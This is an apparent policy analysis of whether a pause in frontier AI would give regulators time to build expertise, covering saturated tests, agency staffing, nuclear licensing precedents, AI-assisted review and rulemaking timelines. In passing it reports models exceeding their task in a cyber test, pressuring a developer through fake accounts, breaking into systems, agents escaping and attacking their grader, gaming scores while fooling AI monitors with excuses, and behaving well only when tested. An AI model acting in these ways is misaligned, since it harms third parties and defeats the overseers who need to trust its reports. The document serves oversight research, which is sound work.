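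Banning industry recruits would protect the agency's independence but leave it with few people who understand how companies build and test their models. It would be better to hire them, keep them off work involving their former employers at first, and leave final licensing decisions to permanent officials. The agency could also pay departing staff to wait a year before joining a company they had overseen. If 30 people a year left an agency of 200, paying each of them $195,000 would cost about $5.9 million, or 6% of the agency's budget if its cost per post matched CAISSI's.

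## Can regulators build expertise while the frontier stands still?

A regulator that can't hire enough people from AI companies has to train its own, and its recruits need models to practise on. During a pause they could study the same few models for months or years, which would probably make them much better at testing those models. It is less clear how well they could judge the first new model after the pause.

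### How quickly tests go out of date

An evaluation is saturated, and stops being useful, once models pass nearly all of it, because better models can't score much higher. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities without building harder tasks. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated too, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is.

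Harder tests take longer to make. METR (2026) reported that AI agents can already recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a job that can take people weeks. To measure human performance on a task that long, evaluators have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on it.

A rough calculation shows how the pace of progress affects a test's useful life. METR originally found that the length of task AI agents can complete, measured by the time a person would need, doubled about every seven months. Suppose evaluators write a test whose hardest tasks are eight times as long as today's models can manage. At that rate, models will outgrow it after three doublings, or 21 months. If the evaluators need nine months to build and check the test, they can use it for 12 months.

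| Doubling time | Months until models outgrow the test | Months of use after nine months of building |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 42 | 33 |
| 7 months | 21 | 12 |
| 3.5 months | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| Pause | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

The nine months is a guess, but the 3.5-month row is plausible given the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who assessed this doubling found it on well-specified tasks. At that speed, a test written into government standards might be obsolete on publication. Tests would still age a little during a pause, because people would keep building better tools around existing models.

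Evaluators also have little time with each new model. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten working days before its release. METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

### Studying one model thoroughly

Investigating a single failure can take longer than a model stays at the frontier. On 4 August 2026, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond its task in a cybersecurity test and affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Mythos 5.1 had already been out for weeks when Anthropic published its detailed study, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting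 incident* (2026), on 23 October, alongside an independent one from UK AISI.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of the 43 test runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. With ten times as many runs and the same share of failures, the range would narrow to between 17% and 25%. Evaluators could also change one condition at a time, such as whether the model has reason to think the internet connection is real.

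Experiments like these might settle a disagreement between Anthropic and UK AISI. Newer models behaved better in this kind of test, and XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations differ over whether the cause is better training or the models' awareness of being tested. The answer matters to a regulator because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test would pass an inspection and still be dangerous.

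Old records contain failures that nobody has noticed yet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models broke into outside systems. In August, staff collecting files for METR found transcripts that the search had missed, which showed a fourth break-in, dating from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, using Claude to read the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious. Regulators could do much of this searching during a pause without any new models.

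Watching a fixed model in use for longer also gives regulators more evidence about its risk. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), weeks of public use without a major incident raised the group's confidence about Claude Opus 4.6. If the risk is the same every week, eight weeks without an incident show with 95% confidence only that the weekly chance of one is below 31%. Two years without an incident would lower that limit to 2.8%.

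An agency that relied only on the absence of catastrophes would need about 298 months (25 years) without one to show with 95% confidence that a model met the limit Lifland and colleagues proposed, a 1% chance of catastrophe per month. To show this sooner, the agency would need to understand why models behave as they do.

### What outside reviewers still can't establish

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this understanding barely exists. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims,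 which are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence first, and to publish as much of it as they can so that other scientists can check their reasoning.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report illustrates the problem (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that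 its methods would detect a higher risk.

The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker with each more capable model. A pause would keep that argument valid while researchers looked for a better one, which seems to be one of the strongest reasons to expect a pause to help regulators.

METR's October review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. During a pause, outsiders would still need a legal right or the company's consent to see such examples.

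In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had much better access for this study. According to the study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version, saying that it could help other developers. Researchers at both organisations had seen that evidence and were still unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

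| Open question | Main obstacle | Would a pause help? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the most a model can do? | The tests are too easy | Yes, evaluators could build harder ones before the next model arrives |
| Does it behave well when nobody is testing it? | It may recognise tests | Partly, if researchers find a better method |
| How well does a company monitor its models? | Outsiders can't see all the evidence | Only if they also get access |
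| How much does AI speed up AI research? | Secrecy, and no accepted measure | Partly, but much of the research would stop |

### The nuclear regulator's long lull

The slump in reactor orders let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concentrate on existing plants, but an agency's skills can decline when nobody applies to build anything new. The NRC kept thousands of staff, who had no applications for new plants to review for almost three decades.

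During the lull in US reactor orders, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission combined the construction permit and operating licence into a single licence in 1989, and it had approved three standard reactor designs by 1999. Officials can therefore write rules and judge designs during a lull. But the commission was still finishing guidance in 2007, when companies planned to submit 20 applications for 31 reactors within 18 months.

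The NRC had far more trouble finding reviewers. GAO's *NRC's Workforce and Processes for New Reactor Licensing Are Generally in Place* (2007) gives the numbers:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2005 | A new energy law offers incentives for reactors, and the NRC speeds up its preparations |
| October 2006 | The NRC opens an Office of New Reactors |
| August 2007 | The office has about 350 staff, a tenth of the agency |
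| 2008 | It plans to have about 500 |
| 2010 | The NRC plans to have about 4,000 staff in all, up from 3,100 |

GAO found that some critical posts were still vacant in 2007 and that in-depth training on the reactor designs was unfinished. The NRC planned to give about a third of the following year's review work to contractors. It expected each of the first applications to take 100,000 hours of staff time, or about 60 person-years.

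The rebuilding mostly worked. In February 2012 the NRC licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, almost four years after receiving the application and close to its 42-month target. But companies built few of the other planned reactors, and the agency shrank to under 3,000 staff by the early 2020s. In 2023 it again lacked the people to license new designs, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC staffing shortfall will clog licensing of new reactors, GAO says* (2023).

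A short AI pause would do much less damage. If 15% of evaluators leave each year, an agency keeps 72% of its original staff after two years, 44% after five and 1% after 28. AI evaluators could also regain practice faster than nuclear engineers. Stein and colleagues estimate that the critical tests on one model would take 2 to 19 person-years. At that rate, an agency could assess several models with the effort that one reactor application required.

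The reactors of 2007 resembled the ones the NRC already knew. They were cooled with ordinary water, and GAO noted that the technical basis for the commission's decisions had stayed much the same. GAO left out designs cooled by liquid metal or gas because they were so different. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that supports advanced reactors, says developers of such designs find licensing hard because the NRC tailored its procedures to large water-cooled plants. The NRC's decades of experience helped it much less with unfamiliar technology than with the kind it already knew.

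### Would the skills carry over to new models?

The next frontier model might resemble the last one, as the water-cooled Vogtle reactors resembled older ones, or it might be as different as a reactor cooled by liquid metal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues against severe hidden misalignment partly from the company's experience with its earlier models. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. If they do, even an excellent understanding of old models could give regulators false confidence.

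The compute overhang makes a sudden change more likely after a long pause. If each year chips get 40% better and methods get 50% more efficient, then after two years a company with the same budget could train a model with (1.4 × 1.5)² = 4.4 times as much effective computing power. After five years, it could use 41 times as much. Without the pause, regulators would have seen several models in between.

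A government could restore some of those missing steps by making companies restart gradually. For example, it could let them double the effective computing power, wait for evaluators to compare the new model with their predictions, and then let them double it again. Reaching 4.4 times the starting level would take three steps, and reaching 41 times would take six. At three months a step, the restart would last 9 or 18 months. Officials would have to measure improvements in training methods as well as chips, which is harder than measuring chips alone.

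During the pause, regulators could also estimate how well their skills would transfer to newer models. They could design a test using only models from 2024 and 2025, predict how Mythos 5 would behave, and check the prediction. This would work only if companies had saved the old models and let officials use them. If a method failed on an existing model, it would probably fail on a future one too, but success would be weaker evidence that it would keep working.

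Some knowledge comes only from watching a company train a model. Engineers see which problems appear halfway through a run, what they try in response, and whether that fixes the cause or hides the symptom. This is the sort of reason Amodei wants embedded evaluators to help assess training processes as well as finished models. During a pause, evaluators could read the logs of old runs and interview the engineers, but they couldn't ask for an extra measurement from a run in progress.

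### When would a pause teach the most?

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from the models of the time, which were too weak to act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them for that purpose to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

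He is largely right about misaligned agents. Nobody in 2023 could have studied an incident like the escape of OpenAI's agents, which worked together and tried to break into the program that graded them. Researchers could have imagined versions of the problem but would have had to guess which ones mattered.

Regulators could have learned more than Amodei suggests. In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published an algorithm that finds text that gets past chatbots' safeguards, and it worked on models from several companies. UK AISI staff now use automated attacks for the same purpose. Governments could also have used the time to hire evaluators, arrange access and set up secure computers, none of which required dangerous models. Amodei also has a stake in the question, since Anthropic was behind OpenAI in 2023 and a pause would have kept it there.

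His argument implies that regulators would learn most from a pause when models already show the dangerous behaviour but can't yet do catastrophic harm with it. METR's October review suggests that the models of mid-2026 fit this description, but their successors may not fit it for long. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take control of computers across the whole internet. If he is right, the best time for a pause could end as early as March 2027.

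In the 2023 debate, some participants wanted to pause just before AI became dangerous. A government would have to recognise that moment, and current methods are too slow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders therefore learned of a possible warning 16 weeks late. If a government can't measure how close the danger is, it should probably pause too early, even though it would learn somewhat less from the models.

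### A halt, continued experiments or slower progress

What regulators learn also depends on which activities stop.

| Rule | What regulators could learn | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt on training and on experiments that change a model | How existing models behave in tests and in public use, and what old records show | How training produces a behaviour |
| Halt on more capable models, with experiments on existing ones | The same, and whether tests find faults that researchers have planted | Whether the tests work on a more capable model |
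| Slower progress | How well predictions about new models hold up | Long, undisturbed study of one model |

Experiments on existing models would let evaluators measure their own mistakes. Researchers could train a hidden fault into each of 20 copies of a model and mix them with normal copies for evaluators to test. If the evaluators found 18 of the 20 faults, their first estimate would be that their tests miss about one fault in ten. Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so the true miss rate could be higher. Inspectors would also have to make sure companies didn't use these experiments to improve their models.

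Slower progress, unlike a full halt, would give regulators new models to learn from. Suppose evaluators learn half of what they can from a model in the first six months, and half of the remainder in every six months after that. In a two-year halt, they would learn 94% of what they could from one model. In four six-month halts, each followed by a new model, they would learn half of what they could from each of four models, about twice as much in total if the lessons don't overlap. In practice many would overlap, so the advantage would be smaller.

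After the four short halts, there would also be more capable models at the end of the two years, and regulators would have studied each only half as well as they could. That may be acceptable while the models can't do catastrophic harm. Once models might be able to, regulators would have more reason to understand one thoroughly before anyone trains the next.

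## Could AI systems do part of the regulator's work?

Governments could still use existing models during a pause. If those models can read a developer's safety report or search test records, an agency could do the same work with fewer evaluators, and the slow growth of its staff would matter less. AI would probably also become cheaper to use if a pause freed companies' computing power to serve customers.

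A pause would also make these tools easier to check. The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. By May 2026, Elsa was on version 4.0, and the agency had replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini (Athni, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, 2026). Tests of one version are weak evidence about the next. During a pause, an agency could test one model thoroughly and rely on it for years. But its tools would also improve more slowly, so this helps only if current models are already good enough for the work.

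### Reading safety documents

The clearest published figures come from nuclear licensing. In March, the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool called Gordian had turned a safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page part of a licence application in one day, which normally takes a team four to six weeks. Gordian also listed information missing from the source documents. That could help a regulator as much as the fast drafting, because the Atomic Energy Commission's reviewers spent so much time asking applicants for missing information.

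The test was small. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Gordian wrote one chapter about a generic design from openly available documents, and that the expert who reviewed it thought it was about as good as a normal first draft. The tool had trouble telling a reactor's safety limits from its normal operating ranges, a serious weakness in a safety document. The one-day figure also leaves out the time the expert spent checking the chapter. It measures the applicant's work rather than the regulator's, and regulators may have more to read if applicants can write faster.

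Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said in June that AI was shortening the agency's own reviews, by months according to the headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. The NRC is trying out its internal AI tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant, and its staff use Microsoft's Copilot in other reviews. But the agency also began drafting its safety evaluations earlier in each review and cut its estimates of review time by at least 15%, according to NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies*. A statement at the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to examine NRC’s proposed FY 2027 budget* (2026) attributed faster licensing to changes that Congress ordered in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. AI probably contributed, but it is hard to tell how much because so many things changed at once.

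*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) gives much larger figures for one proposed system, with 65% less time for a nuclear review and up to 77% less labour. Dave adds that adoption would require commitment from both industry and government, so these figures are best treated as an estimate of what might be possible if both cooperated.

The evidence from the FDA is more mixed. *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule* (Regulatory Focus, 2025) reported that the agency's commissioner cited one scientific reviewer's experience to support the launch of its AI tool Elsa. *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that some staff found it accurate and helpful, while others said it gave wrong answers. Athni reports that early versions invented studies or misrepresented real ones. The new version can search more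 than 40 previously separate FDA systems, which should save reviewers time. But this also allows one retrieval error to spread through a whole review, and Athni warns that finding and correcting such errors could make reviews longer.

### Examining records of model behaviour

AI evaluators have even more to read than drug reviewers. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which a Claude agent had to carry out a machine-learning project and write a paper about it. The agent started 79 sub-agents, and together they produced almost 13 million tokens (words or parts of words). At 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read it all.

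Transect, a free tool from UK AISI, turns such a record into a report with a timeline. Part of the software extracts plain facts, such as when a human operator sent a message. AI models then divide the run into phases and label what the agents were doing, and reviewers can trace each label back to the original text. In this case, the agents spent most of their effort on operational work and writing the paper and did little sustained work on developing hypotheses, which someone who read only the finished paper could easily have missed.

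Pilditch and colleagues caution that several AI judges may agree on a label and still all be wrong, so evaluators need to compare some of the labels with an expert's own. Results can also depend on which model does the judging and how the evaluators define the categories.

Both institutes have already used AI in this way. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 test records and found refusals and tool faults, which can make a model look less capable than it is. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that the American centre used AI to find and fix cases of models cheating in its tests.

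At a larger scale, people could not do the work at all. When Anthropic looked for break-ins by its models, Claude read 9.2 million transcripts. At five minutes each, reading them would take a human staff about 430 person-years. In such cases AI lets an agency examine far more records, but it frees few staff, because no agency would have assigned 430 people to the task.

### Rules, incident reports and logs

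A model could probably draft a rule from existing standards, much as Gordian drafted a licence chapter, and save weeks of writing. But consultation, political approval and lawsuits often take longer than the writing. AI could help officials sort public comments on a draft, though companies and campaigners can use the same models to send more comments.

For incident reports, the nearest example is again the FDA, where Elsa summarises reports of side effects and helps staff pick targets for inspection. The FDA receives roughly two million reports a year on drugs alone, so saving even a little time on each would add up. An AI regulator overseeing about five developers might receive very few formal reports at first, so it could get more out of using AI to search for incidents that nobody reported. Transluce's *Research* page includes outside investigations of this kind, including one from September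 2026 into AI agents that targeted US and Canadian government websites.

AISI's *Blog* describes how engineers used frontier models in July 2026 to look for security mistakes in the institute's own cloud systems. Inspectors could check a developer's settings the same way if they had access to them. Ordinary software can use computing logs to add up how many chips a company used, but it is harder to establish what each job was for. Under the rule that reserves a share of computing power for safety research, an AI could read all of a company's published safety code instead of a sample, but the company could still describe capability research in misleading terms.

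### How many staff could AI save?

The table shows roughly how these tools might change the number of staff an agency needs to test 15 models a year. Stein and colleagues estimate that most of the labour in the critical tests goes into provoking dangerous behaviour and looking for hidden abilities. The calculation assumes that AI reduces the labour for those two tasks, while people still judge the results and manage the project. The last column is based on CAISI starting with 33 people and growing by 25% a year.

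| Labour saved on the two tasks | Staff needed | Years for CAISI to reach the higher number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120–450 | 11.7 |
| Half | 100–290 | 9.7 |
| Four-fifths | 90–190 | 7.8 |
| All | 90–120 | 5.8 |

Halving the labour would save about two years if thorough tests need many people, but little if they need few, because most of the agency's staff would then be inspectors, lawyers and other officials. Even if AI fully automated both tasks, CAISI would still take almost six years to reach the staff it needs, much longer than most proposed pauses. AI might also help the agency grow faster by doing some of the training of recruits, an effect the table leaves out.

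### Why governments adopt AI slowly

Companies have generally adopted AI faster than governments, a difference often called the AI adoption gap. In late 2024, Amazon Web Services surveyed 839 people who make technology decisions in the public sector, and only 12% said their organisation had adopted generative AI. The share is surely higher now, but many of the obstacles to adoption remain.

Before a regulator could use an AI tool, it would have to procure the tool and get security approval for it. US agencies normally need cloud software to pass FedRAMP, a government-wide security review. In 2025, the agency that buys much of the government's technology reportedly wanted to use Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, but turned to another product because Cursor's developer did not plan to seek this approval. A tool that handles unreleased models or classified weapons data would need to pass even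 stricter checks.

Old computer systems cause further delay. Until the FDA brought its separate systems together, staff had to gather documents and enter them into Elsa by hand. In August, Sall said agencies need better data and clearly documented procedures before the next phase of AI adoption, according to MeriTalk's *NRC Data Chief* (2026). She had earlier defended the NRC's "small steps", saying that moving too fast would set the agency back (FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*, 2026).

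Agencies also need people who can recognise when an AI system's answer is wrong. The NRC lost 510 employees in 16 months, including many senior specialists, and hired 59, a commissioner told senators in May (Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026)). The FDA's parent department dismissed about 3,500 FDA staff in April 2025 before rehiring some. Athni adds that reviewers who rely on AI summaries may gradually lose the skill to judge the original evidence. An agency that cut experts because it expected AI to replace them would lose the people who could judge whether the AI was doing their work properly.

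A new AI regulator would in some ways be better placed than the FDA or the NRC to use AI tools. It would have few old systems and many engineers, and UK AISI already builds its own tools. Slow purchasing would also matter less during a pause, because a model that took a year to approve would still be close to the best available. But an agency that waited for an emergency before installing a tool might not have time to test it.

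### Using a company's model to review the company

The best models come from the companies that a frontier AI regulator would oversee. A regulator that used Claude to examine Anthropic would depend on Anthropic for its tools, and the company might learn what inspectors were looking for from how they used them. Using a competitor's model would avoid part of that problem but could expose one company's secrets to another. The FDA's arrangement offers some protection because Elsa runs in a secure cloud environment and the model isn't trained on staff queries or data that companies submit.

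The FDA's switch to Gemini shows that an agency can change supplier, though it then has to test the replacement. A regulator could also run open-weight models on its own computers. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models were only months behind closed models on cyber tasks, so they may be good enough to sort records. Transluce is training models specifically to answer questions about the behaviour of other models. A pause that applied only above a set level of capability or computing power could still allow this work.

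Shared errors may be harder to avoid. *Hodoscope*, a post about a tool that helps people supervise AI agents, describes agents that gamed the scoring of a test and then gave a sophisticated excuse. AI monitors frequently accepted the excuse, possibly because developers had trained the monitors and agents in similar ways. This is one group's experience and the explanation is uncertain, but an agent under review writes much of the text that the reviewing model reads, so it has many chances to persuade that model.

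Suppose a company's AI monitor misses 10% of faults, and a regulator's monitor also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, 1% of faults escape both. If the regulator's monitor misses 60% of the faults that the company's missed, 6% escape both. A regulator could estimate how much the two monitors' misses overlap by planting faults, and reduce the overlap by using models from several developers and having people read a random sample of the records.

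### Who would be responsible for the decision?

An American court can overturn an agency's decision if the agency did not explain it reasonably. A company that lost its licence would have strong grounds for appeal if the explanation cited a study that an AI had invented. Transect records which models labelled each passage, the label each one gave and any later changes. This record would help an agency defend its findings. Running the same models again can produce different labels, so the agency would have to keep the original results. The official who signs the decision would also have to understand the evidence well enough to defend it without the tool.

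Replacing officials with AI could also weaken a constitutional check. Officials limit what a president or minister can do because they can refuse an unlawful order, resign, or tell the legislature. In September 1972, President Nixon's lawyer gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of several hundred supporters of Nixon's opponent to investigate. With the Treasury secretary's backing, Walters locked the list in a safe and did nothing with it. A government that wanted to block a disfavoured company's model on false grounds would likewise need evaluators to write the findings and lawyers to defend them. If AI did both jobs, the government would need fewer people to agree. An AI might refuse too, but the government could change its instructions or choose another model.

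Saved logs could make such abuse easier to prove if courts, legislators or an independent inspector could see them. There is also much less reason to worry when AI only assists evaluators, because an evaluator who uses Transect to examine ten times as many records can still object to a false finding. But part of automation's appeal is that an agency would need 120 people instead of 450, and that reduction is also dangerous because it leaves fewer people who might object.

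### What would show that AI saves years?

An AI's speed at writing one document is weak evidence that a regulator will be ready sooner. A better trial would randomly assign similar cases to teams with and without the tool, then measure mistakes and all staff hours, including time spent checking the AI's output. If both groups found about 85% of the faults planted in the cases and the group with AI needed half the hours, the tool would have saved labour without an obvious loss of accuracy. The saving would be hard to defend if the group with AI found only 60%. The trial would need many cases, because with only 20 planted faults, a few lucky finds could hide a real difference.

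Agencies should also report the time from application to final decision, since speeding up one step saves no time if the case then waits for a lawyer or a hearing. The number of AI tools in use is a poor substitute for this measure, and the count can be incomplete. NRC's *AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, leaves out classified, sensitive and research uses.

The most useful measurement for a regulator that still has to grow would be how soon new evaluators can work alone. If recruits with AI tools were ready after five months instead of nine, and missed no more faults than recruits without them, their trainers could take on new recruits sooner, so the agency would grow faster.

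## How long would licensing and inspection of AI developers take to set up?

A government starting with no law would probably need about five years to get licensing and inspection of frontier AI working, though one that already had a capable testing institute might need only about two. These are rough estimates based on how long similar steps have taken in other industries and under the first AI laws.

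A regulator's lead time is the time from the decision to create it to the day it works in practice. Some steps can overlap, such as training inspectors and writing the rules, so the lead time depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another.

### How long each step has taken

| Step | Shortest case | Longest case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 2 months (US airport security, 2001) | 39 months (EU AI Act) |
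| Leaders and first staff | 3 months (NRC) | 12 months (CFPB) |
| Detailed rules | 6 months (US offshore drilling) | 56 months and unfinished (US cyber incidents) |
| Technical standards | 9 months (EU code for general-purpose AI) | About 42 months (EU standards for high-risk AI, as planned) |
| Trained inspectors | 9 months | 15 months, or 3 to 4 years to lead a bank examination |
| Accredited auditors | 5 months (cloud services for US agencies) | 20 months (EU medical devices) |
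| First inspections | 3 months (an estimate) | 16 months (US audit firms) |
| Court challenge | 4 months (US ban on non-compete clauses) | 16 months (US net neutrality rules) |

The US government accredited auditors quickly where standards already existed. The White House set up its security programme for cloud services in December 2011, and officials accredited the first nine assessors by May 2012. They could do this because NIST had already published the security controls that assessors would check. The Pentagon's cybersecurity scheme for contractors took longer. The Pentagon published the first version in January 2020 and had its first authorised assessor in June 2021, but began writing the requirement into contracts only in November 2025. AI looks more like the Pentagon's case, because hardly any firms can audit a frontier developer and there is no agreed standard.

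The three-month estimate for a first inspection assumes that evaluators do Stein and colleagues' month-long tasks one after another. The American audit regulator, the PCAOB, was ready to operate in April 2003 and published its first inspection reports in August 2004. Penalties can take even longer. The European Commission opened a case against the social network X under the EU's law on online platforms in December 2023 and fined the company two years later.

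A lawsuit delays a regulator only if the court suspends or cancels the rules. The net neutrality rules of 2015 took effect while companies challenged them in court, but a Texas court cancelled the ban on non-compete clauses before it took effect. Since 2024, American courts have stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so a vague term in an AI law would give companies more grounds to sue.

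### Writing the rules

Rulemaking is how an agency turns a statute into detailed, binding rules. In the United States, the agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, and publishes a final version with its responses. For important rules, the White House can spend up to 90 days reviewing the draft and another 90 on the final version. With the usual 60 days for comments, these stages alone can take 240 days.

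GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) found that 16 rules at four agencies took about four years on average, with a range of one year to nearly 14. GAO later found an average of more than seven years for workplace safety standards. Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong's *Time and Rulemaking* (1992) found an average of about three years at the Environmental Protection Agency. Important and disputed rules dominate these samples. Jason and Susan Yackee studied a much broader set in 2010 and found little sign that the rulemaking procedure delays most rules. A rule on licensing frontier AI would be important and disputed, so the longer averages are probably the better guide.

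The closest cautionary example for AI regulation is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but only once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has issued final rules. Congress gave CISA two years to propose the rules and another 18 months to finalize them.

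| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | CIRCIA becomes law |
| April 2024 | CISA publishes its proposal |
| October 2025 | CISA misses the statutory deadline |
| May 2026 | CISA misses a new target date |
| 1 October 2026 | The final rule goes to the White House for review |
| 10 November 2026 | The review is still pending |

The two missed dates come from *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026), and the last two entries come from *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

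Much of the argument is about which incidents must be reported. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) lists four tests that CISA proposed, any one of which would make an incident reportable: a "substantial" loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, a "serious" effect on safety, a "significant" disruption of operations, or a "significant" compromise through a third party. Companies objected that this would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, according to a law firm's briefing, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA planned more public meetings for March and April 2026, but a lapse in its department's funding delayed them until June, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

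CISA was a working agency with experienced staff when it began, so a lack of people can't explain most of this. An AI regulator would have the big advantage of overseeing far fewer companies, which means fewer comments to answer and fewer special cases. There are about five frontier AI developers, while Poireault quotes an estimate that CIRCIA covers about 316,000 organisations. But officials have much less experience with AI systems that deceive their developers than with cyber incidents, whose definition people have argued about for decades.

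### What the first AI laws show

| Law | Adopted | First duties | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force August 2024 | August 2025 | Enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | In force August 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | Originally due from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | January 2026 | Penalties available from the same date |
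| New York, RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | January 2027 | Penalties available from the same date |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | January 2027 | Independent audits from 2028 |

Duties that a developer can meet by publishing documents take effect 3 to 12 months after a law is signed. California was fastest, because its law mostly requires developers to publish safety frameworks that the large ones already had. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, six months before the governor signed it, so its first duties begin about 18 months after that vote. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has already opened registration. Illinois gives developers about five months to prepare for its basic duties and about a year and a half to prepare for audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says no other state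 had required before.

Europe's longest delay came from technical standards. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, were meant to rely on detailed standards from the European standards bodies. The Commission requested these in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The bodies missed that date and later aimed for the end of 2026. In July 2026 an amending law postponed the rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies will have to comply 40 to 48 months after the Act came into force, instead of the 24 to 36 months first planned.

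The EU did better with general-purpose models. Independent experts began drafting a code of practice in September 2024 and finished in July 2025, about ten weeks late. The code is voluntary, which saved time, and it lets developers choose many of their own tests, so it is weak evidence that a government could write binding pass marks in nine months.

The date a legal duty takes effect also doesn't show whether it works. The EU's duty to report serious incidents has applied to frontier developers since August 2025, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the meaning of "serious incident" is still unclear. Legislators wrote the definition for finished AI products before they added rules for general-purpose models. It covers harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects, so it might not cover a cyberattack by a model. The Commission's guidelines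 do count serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts.

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July escape of its agents. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report the May incident.

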